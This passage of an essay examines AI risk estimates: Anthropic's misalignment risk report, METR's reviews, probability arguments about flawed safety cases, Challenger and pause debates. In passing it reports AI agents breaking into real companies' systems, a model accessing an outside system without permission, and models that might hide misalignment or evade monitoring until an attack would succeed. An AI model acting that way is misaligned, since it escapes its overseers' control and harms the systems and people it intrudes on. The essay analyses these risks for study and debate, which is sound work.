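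These ratings depend on assumptions about capability, alignment and monitoring. On capability, Anthropic assumes its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight without leaving evidence. It also argues that a catastrophic attack would take many steps and that current models aren't good enough to get them all right.

On alignment, Anthropic says it had not seen severe, widespread misalignment in earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. The company was less sure of the second point after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

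On monitoring, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try something harmful many times, that some attempts would happen where the company was watching, and that it would notice at least one and fix the problem. Suppose it has a 10% chance of noticing each attempt. If a model makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of noticing at least one is:

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

If one attempt is enough, the chance is only 10%. The argument therefore holds up well against slow, repeated sabotage but is much weaker against a single decisive act.

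### What a clean record is worth

Much of this reasoning depends on the assumption about covert capabilities. Anthropic repeatedly argues that it has looked for a kind of misalignment, has not found it, and can therefore treat it as unlikely. This argument is reasonable only if the company would probably have found the misalignment if it existed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that Anthropic would find evidence in 90% of such cases. If it looks and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%:

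(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the model is good at hiding, and Anthropic would find evidence in only 10% of such cases, the same clean record leaves the chance at about 9%. The first limitation Anthropic lists in its assessment is that the model's covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would then fail too.

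A model's safety record can also look better than it is. Earlier in the year METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of the model had accessed a real outside system without permission during a test in January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. METR's statement was correct because it concerned public use, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the test incident at the time.

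Mowshowitz objects more generally that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out others. The assessment covers deliberate harm and leaves out honest mistakes, but he thinks most of the damage in OpenAI's incidents was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do. He expected better arguments from Anthropic, so reading the ones it gave made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, and he praises the company for disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet.

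### The same verdict on weaker grounds

METR published its review of the August assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

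The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's own report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so their agreement is not a second measurement of the risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

It may seem pedantic to care about the reasons when everyone agrees on the answer. A made-up example shows why the reasons matter. Two people both put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, but the first trusts the company's alignment work and monitoring, while the second relies almost entirely on the model's lack of ability:

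| | Model could succeed | Model would try | Nobody stops it | Risk now | Risk once a model could certainly succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the safeguards | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Relies on limited ability | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

Both people would write "low" in a report today. After a few generations of more capable models, the first would be seriously worried and the second would want to stop.

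It was also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities were limited. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In one newer test, models try to diagnose real problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3% of them and Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff.

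In November METR reported on a different part of Anthropic's assessment, the danger of AI automating research, after getting access to much more private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic had concluded that those models hadn't crossed its early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution, but METR found it plausible that they already had.

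A risk rating can also be reused for models it wasn't meant to cover. When Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest hacking skills of any model the company had released, it again rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and referred readers to the August report. That rating may well have been correct, but if METR is right about why the July models were safe, each more capable model needs a new argument that the risk is low.

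The change may also come suddenly, as Anthropic acknowledges. Mowshowitz explains that this could happen because a model that can tell an attempt would fail has a reason not to make one, so its behaviour could stay good until an attempt was likely to work. Monitoring would then give the least warning about the most capable models.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Anthropic had previously rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In August it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because the summer's hacking incidents had made it less certain. Mowshowitz agrees that doubt about the argument justifies at least "low", and he leans towards "medium". He also notes that Anthropic rates the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment as "low", so the overall rating could hardly have been lower.

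There is a simple formula for this kind of doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability on the assumption that their argument is watertight. The theory behind it might be wrong, though, or the model might leave something out, or someone might have slipped in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

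P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is not. Suppose a company's argument gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and the risk is 2% if it isn't:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 ≈ 1 in 900

The real risk is about eleven times what the company calculated, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A lower calculated risk would hardly help, because even if it were 1 in a million, the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. If the company checked the argument until it was 99% likely to be sound, the total would fall to about 1 in 3,300.

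Good scientists make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Ord and his colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as a test case because some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is wrong, the figure is almost irrelevant. The collider has done no harm, but a machine with a one-in-a-million risk would very probably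 have done none either, so the collider's record is not evidence for 10^−40 in particular.

Independent safety arguments reduce the problem. If a company has two, each 95% likely to be sound and each sufficient alone, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk is then about 1 in 6,700. But two arguments that share an assumption can both be wrong if that assumption is false. Many of Anthropic's claims rely on the same assumption about covert capabilities, so having many claims is less reassuring than it seems.

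### How to get any answer from the formula

The formula follows from the rules of probability, but people have to guess some of its inputs from little evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

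Informed people's guesses can therefore differ enormously. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12%. If the guess about what happens when a safety argument fails varies that much, so does the result. The table keeps the company's calculated risk at 1 in 10,000:

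| Risk if the argument is wrong | Argument 99% likely sound | Argument 95% likely sound | Argument 80% likely sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 2% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 250 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 25 |

Without making any arithmetic errors, a company that wants to release a model can cite the estimate in the top left corner of the table, and a campaigner who wants to stop the release can cite the one in the bottom right. Jensen Huang's 0% isn't in the table because he would have to be certain both that his argument was sound and that it ruled out disaster completely.

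Campaigners are most likely to misuse the formula by treating a flawed safety argument as if it were a disaster. A bridge may still be strong even if an engineer finds a mistake in its calculations. In its review, for example, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still thought the risk was low.

People also tend to apply the formula only to arguments they dislike, but it works just as well against arguments for doom. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, but there is only a 40% chance that the argument is sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. The total risk is 41%, which is still terrifying but less than half the original figure.

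Another worry is that the formula could block almost anything, because someone can always imagine a tiny chance of a huge disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that it has little to do with AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% or less will want to see where they came from.

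The guesses are still worth writing down because "low" has no agreed numerical meaning. If a company published its guess for each term, readers could at least see which one they disputed.

### What NASA's managers believed about the shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, examined NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to its report. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

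Feynman also looked at the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which was a much better guide than the managers' confidence. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought the failure rate might fall to 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and below 1 in 100 with exceptional care. NASA went on to fly 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

The managers had taken comfort from 24 successful flights, but these showed very little. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was:

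0.99^24 ≈ 79%

Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several of those flights. One seal had eroded a third of the way through, which NASA described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was evidence that something was wrong. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

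As a lesson about institutions, this applies quite well to AI. The people responsible for a launch have reasons to believe it is safe, and they can easily mistake near misses for proof that their safeguards work. When agents break into real companies during tests without causing a catastrophe, the break-ins are more like the damaged seals than the successful flights. Anthropic deserves some credit for raising its risk rating after its own near misses, whereas NASA kept flying.

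The shuttle numbers transfer badly to AI because the engineers had thousands of rocket flights to compare the shuttle with, and nobody has a comparable record of powerful AI systems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* plays down this difference, on the grounds that NASA had no large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and that people managing a risk often have to rely on imprecise expert judgement. In addition, *Challenger* is famous because the worried engineers were right. No commission investigates a launch that went well despite engineers' objections, so we can't learn from *Challenger* how often the more alarming estimate is the better one.

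### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer published a set of experiments on why people feel in control of things that depend entirely on chance. In one, office workers bought a $1 lottery ticket. Some chose their ticket and others took the one they were given. Before the draw, an experimenter asked each person their selling price. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

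In another experiment, people bet on drawing a higher card than an opponent. They bet about 50% more when the opponent seemed nervous and badly dressed than when he seemed confident, even though his manner and clothes couldn't affect the cards. Langer concluded that people become overconfident when a game of chance has features they associate with skill, such as choice, competition, practice or familiarity.

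AI companies have all of these features. Their researchers choose the training data, know their models well and compete against capable rivals, so it would be surprising if none of them overestimated their control. But Langer's experiments are weaker evidence about AI than *Challenger* is, because her participants had no influence over the outcome, while a company has a good deal of influence, even if it can't fully predict what training will produce. Some later researchers also had trouble reproducing the lottery result. The experiments are a reason to ask outsiders to check a company's confidence, but they don't show how much of that confidence is mistaken.

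### The opposite error

People can also underestimate control. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if development continues at full speed and 5% if a serious slowdown happens first. If p is the chance of a slowdown, then:

total risk = 5% × p + 20% × (1 − p)

The total is 20% for someone who assumes a slowdown is impossible, about 19% for someone who thinks it is 5% likely, and 14% for someone who thinks it is 40% likely.

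As forecasts, 19% and 20% are almost the same. But a person who treats 20% as fixed has no reason to work for a slowdown, even though in this example each percentage point added to the chance of a slowdown lowers the total risk by 0.15 points. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If the catastrophe is extinction, making a slowdown one percentage point more likely would therefore save about 12 million lives in expectation.

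Fatalism can also help to make itself true, as with Senator Blumenthal's remark that a pause wouldn't happen. If every senator and AI company head decides that a slowdown won't happen because the others won't support it, it won't happen.

Gowers, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal, admits to another reason for avoiding the question. He had resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he didn't want. He asked himself whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his infant grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. People can escape that question by believing either that nothing can be done or that the companies have everything under control.

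None of this shows that a slowdown is worthwhile. If it mainly let less careful developers take the lead, the risk might fall only from 20% to 18%. Each percentage point added to the probability of a slowdown would then reduce the risk by 0.02 percentage points. The delays that companies have accepted so far would postpone dangerous AI by days or weeks, so they could hardly reduce the risk from 20% to 5%.

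A single figure for the risk of catastrophe doesn't show how much that risk depends on what people do. Two people might both say 14%, one because she thinks a slowdown would help greatly and is 40% likely, the other because he thinks the risk is 14% whatever anyone does. They would disagree completely about whether a slowdown is worth pursuing. It is more useful to ask each for two estimates, one with a slowdown and one without.

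### Irving's coin flip and Amodei's dice

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He meant the figure to convey that some of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved, not to be a precise estimate. He expects these disputes to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

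Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies build it and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

Irving and Amodei disagree less than this suggests. Like Amodei, Irving doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He writes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine it. His 50% estimate averages over what people might do. It could, for instance, combine an 80% risk if companies race ahead with a 20% risk if they pause, with even odds on which happens, though he gives no such breakdown. Amodei describes only what the risk would be if people chose well, so comparing his view with Irving's would also require knowing how likely he thinks people are to choose well.

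Each position has a weakness. Unresolved disputes don't by themselves make a disaster 50% likely, just as knowing nothing about a bridge doesn't make it 50% likely to fall. Irving's case for a pause depends less on that figure than on how much a pause would reduce the risk. Amodei's "very small" estimate depends on whether developers can tell if a model is safe, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

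Their real disagreement is about pausing, which Amodei considers both infeasible and undesirable. An undesirable pause would be a mistake even if everyone agreed to it, but if a pause is merely infeasible, its chance is close to zero partly because people like Amodei call it infeasible.
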